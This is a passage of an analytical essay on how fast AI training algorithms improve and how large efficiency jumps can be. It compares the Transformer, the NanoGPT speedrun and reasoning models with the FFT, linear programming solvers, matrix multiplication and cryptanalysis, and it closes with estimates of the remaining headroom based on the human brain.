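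The study's biggest omission is probably data, which it didn't vary. The advantage from better data may not grow with compute as the Transformer's does. Forethought cites a paper in which a developer with enough compute does best without filtering its data. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew. A method whose advantage comes from growing compute can't account for that. Better data is a more natural explanation, and it can arrive in many small batches.

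### The case for small steps

The longest public record of small improvements is for GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about ten times the factor of 76 that Gundlach and colleagues could account for at small scale. The GPT-2 record also covers a shorter period, which starts after the switch to Transformers.

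The 700-fold figure excludes hardware gains, but it isn't a compute multiplier. The paper gives no source for it. It closely matches an estimate of 707 by Whitfill, one of the paper's coauthors, which is described in a note by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities. Whitfill's estimate holds the hardware fixed but measures elapsed time, which software can shorten without reducing the number of operations, by keeping the chips busier or using less precise arithmetic. For the number of operations alone, METR reports that Whitfill and Gundlach both find gains of about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. That compounds to between 27 and 41 times over seven years, so the compute multiplier within the 700-fold fall is only a few dozen.

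A similar-looking number includes hardware gains. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported that matching GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests, though not on prediction error, now costs about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown: 6 times from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips, and 8 from better data. These are guesses, but they show how several moderate improvements can multiply into a large one.

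The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that Gundlach used, has recorded such steps one by one. Volunteers compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold gain. METR used an AI system to help sort the records by how original each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as installing a newer software library or retuning a setting, accounted for about a 21-fold gain. The deeper ideas multiplied that by only about 1.5.

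The records from January 2025 onward, which METR (2026) examines in a later note, show progress by small steps. Together they cut training time by 57%, and no single record contributed more than 8%. Each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of a person's work on average, and that average was surprisingly stable.

The contest doesn't contradict the experiments with LSTMs, though, because its rules keep the model too small for a scale-dependent method to stand out. For comparing rivals, it is more useful to group the gains by where the ideas came from. Techniques that contestants copied directly from existing papers and libraries gave a gain of 6.7 times, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6. A developer that ignored the published literature would therefore fall about 20 times behind, while one that used all of it and lacked only the new inventions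 would fall 1.6 times behind after nearly two years.

### Reasoning models, and Byrnes's reading of the record

Gundlach and colleagues' study ends in 2023, before the switch to reasoning models, which is the most plausible recent jump. Ho and Berg estimate that the switch was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Ordinary progress, at a normal pace of threefold a year, would take about two years to match that. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributes it to reasoning models.

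Reinforcement learning may be a jump of the same kind as the Transformer, with a gain that grows with scale. It rewards a model for correct answers, so a model too weak to find any has nothing to learn from. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stop improving far earlier than large ones, and considers it likely that the gain grows with scale. But nobody has measured the multiplier for reinforcement learning at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Part of the tenfold gain also comes from shifting compute from training to use.

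Byrnes tries to account for the whole record since 2018. Apart from the Transformer, he thinks better learning algorithms have brought perhaps 10 times in total, or about 30% a year. He assigns 2 or 3 times to mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 to the other small changes Gundlach and colleagues examined, and about 2 to tricks they left out. He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories:

- methods that let a model handle long documents, which he considers important but can't quantify;
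- adjustments to particular hardware, which take constant work but have a ceiling, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time;
- better data, including text from stronger models;
- changes such as reasoning, which give models new abilities and have no obvious efficiency figure.

Byrnes therefore disagrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4 times a year. Amodei said that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. Four improvements of 1.2 times and one of 2 times would together give about 4 times in a year. Byrnes objects that 4 times a year over seven years would compound to 16,000 times, which he finds unbelievable for models that were Transformers throughout. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips and the share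 of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%, engineers who restore it to 60% may record a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, though an outside observer would see only more chips.

Unlike Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, Amodei has seen the experiments. Amodei was also describing the rate of progress in 2025, which may have been lower in earlier years, although Byrnes doubts that this accounts for the difference between their estimates. Kaplan's later statement that better methods have driven most of Anthropic's recent progress fits Amodei's account better, unless most of those methods concern data and reinforcement learning, which Byrnes's tenfold estimate doesn't cover. Amodei and Byrnes agree more on the shape of progress than on its speed. Amodei's list has many small gains and a rare large one. Byrnes concludes that researchers quickly get close to the best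 a given design can do with the available data and hardware, and that the exceptions come from changing the design.

### Who finds the jumps and who gains from them

If the largest gains grow with scale, a published method helps the developers with the most compute more than others. Suppose Alder trains with 10^25 FLOP and Birch with 10^22, and both learn of a new method. It multiplies effective compute by 2 at Birch's scale, and that multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so it reaches 16 at Alder's scale. Alder had 1,000 times as much effective compute as Birch before the discovery and has 8,000 times as much afterward. By the strict definition, Alder has no algorithmic advantage, because both use the same method. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that over the past decade, inventions available to everyone benefited the developers with the most compute far more than the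 rest.

Large developers are also better placed to make the discovery. A team limited to 10^19 FLOP could not have noticed the Chinchilla correction, because at that size the two recipes do equally well. Byrnes thinks the mistake lasted until 2022 because it hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. Even a careful team can't easily tell from small runs whether such effects exist. Gundlach and colleagues treat the exponents 0.089 and 0.093 as practically the same, but that difference, if real and lasting, would double the multiplier over seven orders of magnitude. An outsider with a better method may be able to show only a slightly steeper line, and a company would have to risk an expensive run to find out whether the line stays steep.

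Outsiders with little compute can still find useful improvements. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper slope in three days on eight old graphics chips, though they knew in advance which comparison to make. The speedrun also produced Muon, a new procedure for adjusting parameters, which the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. Two leading contestants told METR they had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. But only developers with far more compute could show that Muon works in a large model, and they now benefit from it too.

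Scale helps one large developer much less against another. Forethought argues that growing compute makes a scale-dependent method harder to miss, because the method's advantage eventually exceeds any gain from carefully tuning the old one. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM today. Two companies that train at the same scale are therefore likely to find the same jump, and the first to find it may not be alone for long. The jumps would then widen the gap between the top group and everyone else more than the gaps within the group.

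*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in an appendix. Let A be the quality of a developer's algorithms and T its training compute, and suppose that capability equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer gets more compute. In this case, a developer with few chips could not overtake a rival with many through better algorithms alone, and AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips would face the same limit.

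The appendix also gives a reason to doubt that this pattern is inevitable. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were building large runs and had little reason to look for anything else. Nobody would have an incentive to work on a design that needed far more compute than exists, or the means to test it. By the same logic, a developer that expected to be short of chips for years would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't infer from the history of the Transformer how much such a developer would find, because none of the leading companies has had to try.

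## Efficiency jumps elsewhere in computing

Programmers have looked for faster algorithms since the first computers. For many problems, the record of progress is much clearer than for AI training, because researchers can run an old program and a new one on the same machine or count the steps each one needs. A single idea cut the work by a factor of thousands or even billions for some problems, but decades of research brought almost no improvement for many others.

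A new method can improve an algorithm's growth rate or only its constant factor. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on a problem with n inputs. Making every step twice as fast improves the constant factor, and it doubles the speed at any n. Switching to a method that takes 10n steps improves the growth rate. Both methods take the same number of steps at n = 10, but the new one takes 10 times fewer at n = 100 and 100,000 times fewer at n = 1,000,000. Similarly, some compute multipliers are constant and others grow with scale.

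### One jump, then little left to gain

The discrete Fourier transform turns n measurements, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of n frequencies. Each output is a weighted sum of all n samples, so the direct method takes about n² steps, or 10^12 for a million samples.

The *fast Fourier transform* (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into even- and odd-numbered ones, transforms each half separately, and combines the two results in about n steps. It treats each half the same way until only single samples remain. A million samples can be halved about 20 times, and each round takes about n steps, so the total is n × log₂ n, or roughly 2 × 10^7. The direct method takes about 50,000 times as many steps.

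For six decades nobody knew whether any method was faster than the 1965 algorithm. In November 2026, OpenAI settled the question for linear circuits, the standard theoretical model, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. As Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, the minimum number of steps for n samples is about n times the square root of log n. OpenAI proved that circuits can get arbitrarily close to this growth rate and that none can beat it. For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the most anyone can still gain is a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constant factors. On a logarithmic scale, the 1965 algorithm had already achieved 88% of the possible speedup over the direct method.

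If Alder had kept the FFT secret in 1965, it would have had a 50,000-fold advantage over Birch on problems of this size. Once Birch learned the FFT too, no later secret improvement in growth rate could have put Alder more than about 4.5 times ahead.

OpenAI's first improvement on the FFT, two months earlier, was far smaller. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) describes one refined version, which takes on the order of n × (log n)^0.997 steps for n samples. At a million samples this saves less than 1%, even before counting the constant factor. Halving the work would require an n with about 10^99 digits. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) calls this kind of method faster "in some VERY theoretical sense".

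According to Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, OpenAI also found a way to multiply large integers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, a bound that was "widely believed to be optimal". Experts can therefore be wrong about where a limit lies, although in this case the new method offers almost no benefit at practical sizes.

Constant-factor speedups can matter more than any remaining improvement in growth rate. *FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) reorganized an FFT-based calculation to make better use of graphics chips and ran it up to 7.93 times faster than the standard PyTorch version. A better growth rate could theoretically still give a 4.5-fold gain at a million samples, which is less than that speedup.

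### Linear programming and the 43,000-fold gain

*Linear programming* finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums, for example, how much of each product a factory should make from a fixed supply of steel and labour. *Mixed-integer programming* also requires some quantities, such as the number of planes an airline flies, to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder.

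The best-known figure for progress in this field comes from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, according to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an early draft of a survey by Sherry and Thompson. insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011) attributes this 43-million-fold speedup to faster processors (a factor of about 1,000) and better algorithms (a factor of 43,000). The example became famous through PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, which concluded that algorithms had improved far more than hardware in many areas.

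The 43,000-fold gain is roughly a doubling every year for 15 years, but it comes from a single problem. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold et al., 2022) compared the best solvers from about 2001 with the best from 2020 on many problems. On average, algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programming (about 12% a year) and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming (about 22% a year), while hardware became about 20 times faster.

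Individual problems vary widely around those averages. Koch and colleagues compared old software on an old computer with new software on a new one across nine problems, and found total speed-ups ranging from 33 to 43,725 times. If hardware contributed a factor of about 20 each time, software contributed less than 2 on one problem and more than 2,000 on another. Looking only at the problem with the smallest gain would suggest that algorithms hardly matter.

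The choice of problems affects even the averages. Problems usually enter test collections because they were hard when someone first tried them, and solver companies then tune their software to those collections. Koch and colleagues point out that a researcher could produce any speed-up by adding more problems that the old software can't solve and raising the time limit. They therefore left such problems out of their averages, which they think understates progress considerably. No solver from 2001 could finish 149 of the newer test problems within 24 hours.

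*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a much higher estimate for mixed-integer software, a 780,000-fold speedup between 1991 and 2015, or about 76% a year. The two periods only partly overlap, but much of the difference probably comes from how each study chose its problems and treated the ones that old software couldn't finish. Scher's high estimate for AI training also depends heavily on which models are in the data.

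*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the gains in these solvers to decades of small improvements to many components. Koch and colleagues add that the components often make each other more effective. For example, one routine simplifies the problem by removing some variables, which allows another routine to remove more.

The smooth average also hides jumps. According to Koch and colleagues, a hard mixed-integer problem typically goes from unsolvable to solved in one step, almost always because of a better algorithm. Solving it then gets steadily faster until people consider it easy, after which only hardware makes much difference. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) partly attributes how steady progress in linear programming looked over 21 years to this kind of averaging. A capability index that combines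 dozens of AI benchmarks would smooth out jumps in the same way.

### Breakthroughs that make no practical difference

Linear programming also has a famous theoretical breakthrough that hardly anyone uses. The ellipsoid method, from the 1970s, came with a proof that its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but no implementation has performed well in practice, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023). Commercial software relies heavily on the older simplex method, which has no such guarantee but usually works very well.

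A more recent case is the *minimum spanning tree*, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song solved a decades-old problem by proving that a deterministic algorithm can find it in time proportional to the number of possible links. But the best earlier deterministic method, from 2000, was slower only by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. A method that makes random choices had already achieved proportional time on average in 1995.

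*Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) gives the constant factors, measured by how many times each algorithm compares the costs of two links. The first explicit bound for the new method was 944 comparisons per possible link. Kruskal's 1956 algorithm needs at most about 19 per link when there are a million possible links. That maximum rises as the network grows, but it passes 944 only beyond roughly 10^284 links.

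Zadeh then cut the bound 160-fold within the same month, to 5.824m comparisons. So a very large constant can sometimes shrink a lot once people work on it. Even so, a 2012 version of another old method, Prim's algorithm, guarantees slightly fewer comparisons, about 5.2m, for a network of 100,000 points and a million possible links. Zadeh's count also leaves out the work between comparisons, which includes exhaustive searches in the new algorithm.

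Matrix multiplication matters more for AI, because it makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The school method takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen split each matrix into four blocks and found a way to use seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this within each block reduces the total to about n^2.81 operations. Researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI reached 9/4, or 2.25, in the autumn of 2026 and then proved that no method can have a lower exponent.

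For matrices with 10,000 rows, going from n³ to n^2.25 would cut the work 1,000-fold if the constant factors were equal. A developer with a practical method of this kind would gain a large advantage from it alone. But the constants in the leading method of 1990 and its successors are so large that Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, know of no working implementation. Maier doesn't expect the new result to change practical computing either.

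Ordinary engineering has done much more to speed up matrix multiplication. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a quick test that multiplied two 1,000-row matrices in Python. Three simple nested loops took over two minutes, while a well-tuned library took about 40 milliseconds, more than 3,000 times faster. At that size, lowering the exponent in the running time from 3 to 2.25 would give a speedup of only about 180 times, even if the constant factors were equal.

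Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it is faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large to ever occur in practice. Most of the recent algorithms found by AI appear to be galactic, according to *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026). A search for a better exponent rewards any improvement in the exponent, however large the constant factor becomes. An AI that finds such algorithms might also be good at finding better training methods, but the algorithms don't show that it has reduced the computation needed for any practical task.

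### Where one idea can be worth a factor of millions

The security of RSA, an older encryption method, depends on the difficulty of factoring, which here means finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. Trying every possible divisor of a 1,024-bit number (309 digits) could take about 10^154 steps. The standard formulas, ignoring constants, give about 4 × 10^29 steps for the quadratic sieve, from the early 1980s, and about 10^26 for the number field sieve, from around 1990.

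Several ideas contributed to the first of these gains. The second came largely from one new approach, which was worth a factor of about 3,000. Because that approach improved the growth rate, the gain rises quickly with size, and the same formulas give a factor of about 800 million for a 2,048-bit number.

An attack on HAWK is an even clearer case of an efficiency jump from a single idea. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard, but nobody had deployed it. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that halved HAWK's key strength.

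Halving a scheme's strength in bits makes breaking it far more than twice as fast. A strength of k bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^k steps, so an attack that is twice as fast removes only one bit, and halving the number of bits reduces the number of steps to its square root. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the expected number of steps to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, at 2^38 instead of 2^64, which is fewer by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. An exact halving of the bits would have left 2^32 steps, so at this size the attack falls somewhat short of the claimed halving.

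The phrase "half the key strength" describes how the attack scales with key length, and it means HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended. The attack still takes exponential time, and Anthropic considers the larger versions impractical to break. If a version had a strength of 128 bits and the attack halved it exactly, breaking it would take 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, a reduction by a factor of almost 2 × 10^19.

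The attack relied on a hidden symmetry in the lattice, the grid-like mathematical structure HAWK is built on. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find such a symmetry would allow an attack, but they hadn't established whether one was feasible for HAWK. The scheme had survived two years of expert review before Mythos found the attack in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000.

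Anthropic's other results show how much such gains vary, even for one model in one field:

| Target | Improvement over the best earlier attack |
|---|---|
| Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 | under 10 times |
| AES, with 7 of its 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster |
| HAWK-256 | about 67 million times cheaper |
| LEA, with 13 of its 24 rounds | data needed fell from 2^98 message pairs to under 2^30 messages |

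The attacks on AES and LEA, two widely standardized ciphers, don't work on the full versions.

Factors this large are possible because cryptographers choose problems that would take an infeasible amount of computation to solve with known methods. They usually can't prove that no more efficient attack exists, so an attacker who notices the right structure in a scheme may be able to break it with far less computation.

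### How common large gains are

Cases become famous because something remarkable happened, so they are weak evidence of how often to expect such events. Surveys are better evidence, though each has its own selection problem.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers logical satisfiability, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation, optimization, and machine learning. Grace found that algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as hardware. She chose domains partly because good records existed, and people tend to keep better records of problems on which they are making progress.

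A later experiment gave a similar result for satisfiability, the problem of finding a combination of true and false values that meets a list of conditions. Ho and colleagues describe how researchers revived old machines and software to compare them with new ones. Solvers from 2019 running on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as the old solvers did on new hardware.

In the broadest survey, Sherry and Thompson collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and traced their history through more than 1,137 research papers. A family is all the methods for solving one problem. They counted a method as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with the size of the problem. The average family had only 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm, so this kind of progress comes in rare jumps. Nearly half of the families improved little or not at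 all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because a problem that had taken exponential time became tractable.

The results depend strongly on problem size:

| Problem size | Median yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they could be far too optimistic if galactic algorithms were typical. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual number of steps for 65% of the families and found that constants had not grown systematically. Matrix multiplication seems to be an exception among textbook algorithms. However, the survey excludes approximate methods and cannot measure gains on typical problems, only on worst-case ones. By its standard, most of the improvements in linear programming solvers since 2001 would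 not count as progress.

The research group AI Impacts, which Grace co-founded, looked for sudden jumps across technology. By 2020 it had examined nearly forty trends, from the size of ships to the strength of explosives. It found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate in one step, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps. None of the ten was an algorithm, though few of the trends concerned software. Jumps are probably rarer than these counts suggest, because the researchers picked many of the trends where somebody already suspected one.

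A century of progress can also amount to much less than a hundredfold gain. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 is one of the ten, but its span was less than twice the previous record. Several of the others also came from building something much larger than before, which in AI would be closer to a huge training run than to a better method. The first nuclear weapons are the best example of a new principle that multiplied performance by thousands.

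### Which of these cases AI training resembles

If the Transformer is seen as AI's one great jump, the FFT is the natural comparison. Both replaced an older method, and their advantage over it grows with the size of the problem. Researchers have refined both for years without replacing them. But the Transformer's advantage grows much more slowly. Ten times more samples make the FFT's advantage almost nine times larger, while ten times more compute slightly less than doubles the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

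Day-to-day AI research has more in common with linear programming. Developers in both fields care about results on typical problems and rarely have guarantees. They build systems from many parts that support each other and tune them on public benchmarks. Both fields also depend on hardware to test ideas. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that decent ideas for better algorithms are always plentiful, but that limited hardware makes most of them hard to explore. That would help explain why gains from hardware and algorithms are so often of similar size, and it fits AI research, where experiments use much of the available compute.

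The comparison doesn't explain how fast AI has improved. Even the low estimates for AI training, at around twofold a year, are far above the 12% and 22% that Koch and colleagues found for solvers. AI is a younger field with vastly more money and people. AI developers can also choose better training data, which seems to be where much of the progress has come from, while solver companies have to take the customer's problem as it is.

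If AI follows linear programming, the history of solver companies suggests small gaps between leading developers. Around 2010, the three main commercial solvers had roughly the same average speed on a standard set of problems, according to Koch and colleagues, even though outsiders don't know exactly which techniques each one uses. On individual problems, the fastest solver was up to 1,000 times faster than the slowest, but which one was fastest varied. Someone who tested a single problem could therefore have reported a huge algorithmic advantage for any of the three. The similar averages are weaker evidence for small gaps than they seem, because the founders of Gurobi, one of the three, brought experience from working on its rival CPLEX.

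Anyone who expects an efficiency gain of thousands or millions of times has to argue that AI training is more like cryptanalysis. Nobody has proved that training a capable model requires anywhere near as much computation as it uses today, just as nobody had proved that HAWK was secure. The fact that experts have studied a problem closely is also poor evidence that no big idea remains, since HAWK's reviewers missed the symmetry for two years.

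However, codebreakers try to speed up a computation that someone deliberately made infeasible, while AI developers try to speed up one that they can already run. A gain as large as the one against HAWK-256 would shrink a training run of 10^26 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^18, less than Patel and Han used for each of their small test models. Researchers have done a great many runs of that size, and no published method has come anywhere near producing a frontier model from one. The attack on HAWK also relied on an exact symmetry in a mathematical object that people had designed. Human language and the other things AI models learn have no known structure of that kind.

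A hundredfold gain would not need anything so extreme. The FFT and the number field sieve both easily exceeded it. It is harder to say whether AI training still has room for such a gain, because nobody has a lower bound for it like the ones OpenAI proved for the Fourier transform and matrix multiplication. The Transformer could be like the FFT, which left a factor of 4.5 for later improvements, or like Strassen's method, which saved a factor of 6 on matrices with 10,000 rows and, in theory, left another factor of 170.

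## How much improvement is left

No one has proved a lower bound for AI training, so arguments about how much improvement is left rely on indirect evidence. People who expect a nearby limit point to ceilings in parts of today's methods and to the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, while those who expect a distant one point mainly to the human brain.

### Arguments for a nearby limit

Text is partly unpredictable, so prediction error can't fall below the floor E in the scaling law. But the floor doesn't limit the compute multiplier. When two methods have the same floor, E drops out of the formula for f(C), and one method could need any fraction of the other's compute, however small, to reach a given error above E.

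The floor is also a poor guide to usefulness, because prediction error is an average over all words. Suppose one word in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability of that word from 1% to 90%. The average error falls by ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045, which is too small to notice on a chart, but the model now usually solves the problem.

Human writing may impose a more serious limit. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models get almost all their power from imitating human writing. Imitation quickly brings them up to existing human knowledge, but it is unclear how they would get much beyond that. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument, since it can reward a correct answer that no person has written down.

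Some ways of making training cheaper have obvious limits. Code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast on it. Developers also save money by storing numbers with fewer bits, but they can't go below one, as Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Going from 16 bits to one would cut costs by at most a factor of 16 if costs fell in proportion. Byrnes guesses that this kind of engineering can make a careless first version 20 times cheaper to train, and that savings of about a factor of 3 may still remain to be found many months later. A strict compute multiplier excludes most of these gains.

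Limits on how much each known component can improve don't set a limit for the whole system, because developers can replace components. For example, someone who calculated the maximum speed of LSTM code in 2016 would not have learned how much developers could gain by switching to the Transformer.

Researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first. Economists describe this with a number r, which is how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from an estimate of about 1.4 for image recognition. At that value, another 100-fold gain in efficiency would require cumulative effort to grow about 27-fold. If r were 0.5, effort would have to grow 10,000-fold. Diminishing returns therefore make further improvements take more effort, but they don't show where improvement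 ends, because a constant r implies no limit.

If Byrnes is right that researchers quickly exhaust the possible improvements to a given design, today's approach may be close to its limit. Byrnes contrasts this with the view that very many improvements are possible, that together they are worth orders of magnitude, and that finding them takes thousands of person-years.

The history of video games, as Jacob Cannell describes it in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, supports Byrnes. Programmers reached the limits of each new generation of hardware fairly quickly, and engineers are unlikely to ever get a modern graphics engine running on an Atari 2600, a 1970s console. But game programmers can test a change within minutes, while AI developers can afford few full-scale training runs, so they may stay far from the limits of their hardware for much longer.

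The weakest argument for a limit uses the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a method sees the bits 010101 and has to guess the next one. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so on average no method does better than tossing a coin. Averaged this way, a Transformer is no better than an LSTM or random guessing, but it is much better than both on real text, because real text has patterns and most possible sequences have none. The theorems don't rule out a method that learns real patterns much better than a Transformer does.

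### The human brain as a benchmark

The main argument for large remaining improvements is that people learn to do science, including AI research, within a single lifetime. If this learning takes much less computation than a frontier training run, far more efficient ways of learning must be possible.

The calculation starts with how much computation the brain does. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts, considered four methods of estimating this, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning at that rate takes about 10^24 FLOP.

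The rate per second is very uncertain. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 operations a second at its synapses, the connections between neurons. But only a small share of these connections are active at any moment, and graphics chips handle such sparse work badly. Allowing for this and for memory limits, Cannell puts the equivalent of a lifetime at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP on graphics chips. Byrnes's guess is lower. He thinks a single gaming graphics card could run human-level AI at human speed, and even train it. Such a card does roughly 10^14 FLOP per second, or 10^23 in thirty years.

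Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 FLOP to train, but according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26.

| Compute of a human lifetime | Ratio for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Ratio for a run of 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (one gaming card) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP (Carlsmith's rate) | 100 | 10,000 |
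| 10^26 FLOP (top of Cannell's range) | 1 | 100 |

At the top of Cannell's range, the brain provides no evidence that methods can improve beyond those used for the 2026 Claude models. The length of a lifetime matters much less, since counting 20 years instead of 30 changes the result by only a factor of 1.5.

A fair comparison also requires the model and the person to end up equally capable. A frontier model knows more languages, law and medicine than any human, so part of its compute goes toward knowledge that no single person has, and the ratio understates how efficient its training is. But Byrnes points out that groups of people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without outside help. If a model can't do that, matching a person would take more compute than its training run used, and the true ratio is larger than the one in the table.

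The calculation also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years and may, in effect, have given newborns a great deal of training. The size of the genome limits how much knowledge a newborn can inherit. Davidson and Houlden put the genome's content at about 10^9 bits, while the brain has around 10^14 synapses, so genes can't set the strength of each synapse. They can supply a learning procedure, a rough wiring plan and some instincts. Byrnes believes that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything.

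However, a short recipe can take an enormous search to find. That search doesn't belong in a comparison of training runs, because nobody counts the decades of research behind the Transformer as part of training one. But it matters a great deal when estimating how hard a brain-like method would be to discover, which we can't infer from the brain's existence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. This figure, which is sometimes confused with the previous one, is about energy per operation, which depends on hardware. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the same things with half a million times fewer operations. In a passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky also says that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient, but he gives no calculation for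 that figure there.

### Forethought's estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude

Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimate how much room for improvement will be left when AI fully automates AI research. They count research as fully automated when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

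They first compare this AI with the brain. A run of 10^28 FLOP is four orders of magnitude above a lifetime's 10^24, and they widen this to between two and six to allow for uncertainty. They then ask how much better than a human a learner could be, and estimate a series of separate gains:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
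| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Extending the differences between ordinary and exceptional people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying all the low figures gives about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives almost 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper estimate from 14 orders of magnitude to 10 because some gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from catching up with the brain gives a total of 6 to 16.

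The largest item comes from the Chinchilla result that a language model should train on about 20 pieces of text per parameter. If each synapse counts as a parameter and each second of life as one piece of data, the brain has 10^14 parameters and only 10^9 pieces of data. A smaller network with more data could then reach the same performance with about 30,000 times less compute. But a second of sight and sound may contain far more information than one word, and nobody knows whether brains follow the scaling laws of language models. Without this item, the gain over human learning would still range from about 700 times to 900 million times.

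The gains may also not multiply so neatly, since the separate improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured did not. Davidson and Houlden's high figure requires every item to be near the top of its range at once. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork and call the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty.

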